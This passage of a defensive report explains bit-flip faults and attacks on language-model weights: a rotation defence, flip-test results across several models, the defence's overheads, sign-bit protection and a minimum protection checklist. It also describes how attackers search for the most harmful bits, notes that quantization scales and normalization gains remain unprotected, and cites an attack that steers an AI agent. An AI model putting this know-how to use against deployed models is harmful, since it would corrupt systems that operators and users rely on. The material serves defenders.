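*Rotated Robustness* changes the model so that a flipped bit does less damage. A layer multiplies each entry $x_j$ of its input by a weight $W_{jk}$ and adds up the results. If a fault changes that weight by $\Delta W_{jk}$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y_k = x_j \, \Delta W_{jk}$$

In one layer of OPT-125M, entry 706 reached about 6, while most other entries stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight therefore did about 30 times more harm if that weight multiplied entry 706.

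The method rotates the input with a matrix $Q$ and applies the opposite rotation to the weights in advance:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The two rotations cancel, so an undamaged layer computes the same result apart from rounding. But the large value no longer depends on a few weights. For example, a rotation can turn (6, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 3). Spreading the 6 over 512 entries leaves about 0.27 in each, close to an ordinary value.

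In principle, this also protects attention, because rotation shrinks the large entries that magnify an error in a query or key weight. But the study didn't measure attention shares, and none of the three single flips it examined in detail was in a query or key matrix. Two were in MLPs, and the third was in a value matrix of Llama 2 7B. That third flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800 without changing the head's attention shares.

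### Random flips

In the random-flip scan that motivated the method, the perplexity of an unprotected OPT-125M rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one. Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits, or 0.03 percent of the bits in the main weight matrices, so these results don't show how often a single flip causes a failure. If single bits caused these failures, as they did in the cases that the researchers traced, roughly 180 of the 680 million bits in those matrices can each cause a catastrophic failure, and a random flip would hit one of them about once in 4 million flips.

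The researchers tested the defense on four other models, with 1,000 trials each at the same flip rate:

| Model | Failures without defense | Highest perplexity without defense | Failures with rotation | Highest perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

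Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The evidence of a benefit is therefore strong only for Qwen2.5-7B, because the other models rarely failed even without protection.

### Targeted flips and costs

Rotation made all eight tested models more resistant to targeted bit flips. When an attacker searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them, the unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M took 79 flips to exceed that level and Qwen2.5-0.5B took 99, while the other six models stayed below it throughout the 100-flip test. The attacker repeated the search on each protected model and knew its altered weights, but not the details of the rotation.

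A separate test measured how many bit flips an attacker with full knowledge of the defense would need to recreate a known one-bit failure. The number ranged from 1,906 to 12,197 across three models. An attacker who looked for a new weakness instead might need fewer, so these numbers are not a minimum for every attack.

The attacker could only change the main weight matrices. The method doesn't protect the shared quantization scales or the normalization gains, where one fault affects many weights, so an attacker who knew about the defense would have good reason to target them.

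Rotation slowed prompt reading by 5.2 to 14.1 percent and writing by 0.5 to 9.8 percent on an NVIDIA H200, and it used less than 0.6 percent more storage. It seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in larger models. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.20 with rotation after 30 targeted flips, compared with 5.18 for the unprotected model with no flips.

Much of the protection comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, a rotation method for improving quantization, also had no failures in the random tests and matched the new method on five of the eight models under targeted attack. A model already compressed this way may therefore resist weight changes better than an ordinary one.

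### Protecting only the most vulnerable bits

Galil and colleagues propose a lower-overhead defense against their sign-flip attack, which is to protect only the sign bits that would do the most damage if flipped. These tend to belong to large weights in early layers, so a defender can find them without any data. The researchers report that this makes models substantially more resilient to sign flips.

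Protecting only some sign bits would leave other bits exposed, and Galil and colleagues found that flips in exponent bits can damage language models even more than sign flips. Protecting every sign bit would still leave the exponent bits exposed. In a 16-bit format, storing a second copy of all the sign bits takes 6.25 percent more memory, which is as much as error-correcting code (ECC) needs to cover every bit.

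If the most harmful bits are protected, an attacker can also move on to the next most harmful ones. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this by blocking the 50, 75 or 100 most critical bits that its own attack found. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even though the test assumed a defender who knew exactly which bits to protect. That attack aimed to steer an AI agent rather than break a model. Protecting a short list of bits is unlikely to stop either kind of attack, since Guo and colleagues found dozens of bits in one model that each do harm when flipped alone.

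### A minimum set of protections

Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer mainly needs to avoid altered files and malicious software. A shared server also has to protect its memory from other users.

| Stage | Downloaded model on one machine | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Check the publisher's signature, or a hash from a separate source | Accept only signed models from approved publishers |
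| Storage | Keep an untouched copy for comparison | Check the signature again before each load |
| Access | Install software only from trusted sources | Turn on the IOMMU and keep customers who don't trust each other on separate cards |
| Memory | Turn on ECC if the card supports it | Turn on ECC and monitor errors and resets |
| Running model | Save a few prompts and their outputs, and repeat them if the model behaves oddly | Check blocks of weights continuously, or run a fixed test input at regular intervals |

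Both should prefer file formats such as safetensors, because files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened. Rotation is a reasonable addition where memory faults are a serious concern. Attention monitors don't belong in the minimum set, because their published tests cover backdoors rather than damaged weights.

If a check fails, the operator should save the damaged weights for a restoration test, reload a trusted copy and rebuild the KV cache. If errors return on the same graphics card, the operator should replace the card.
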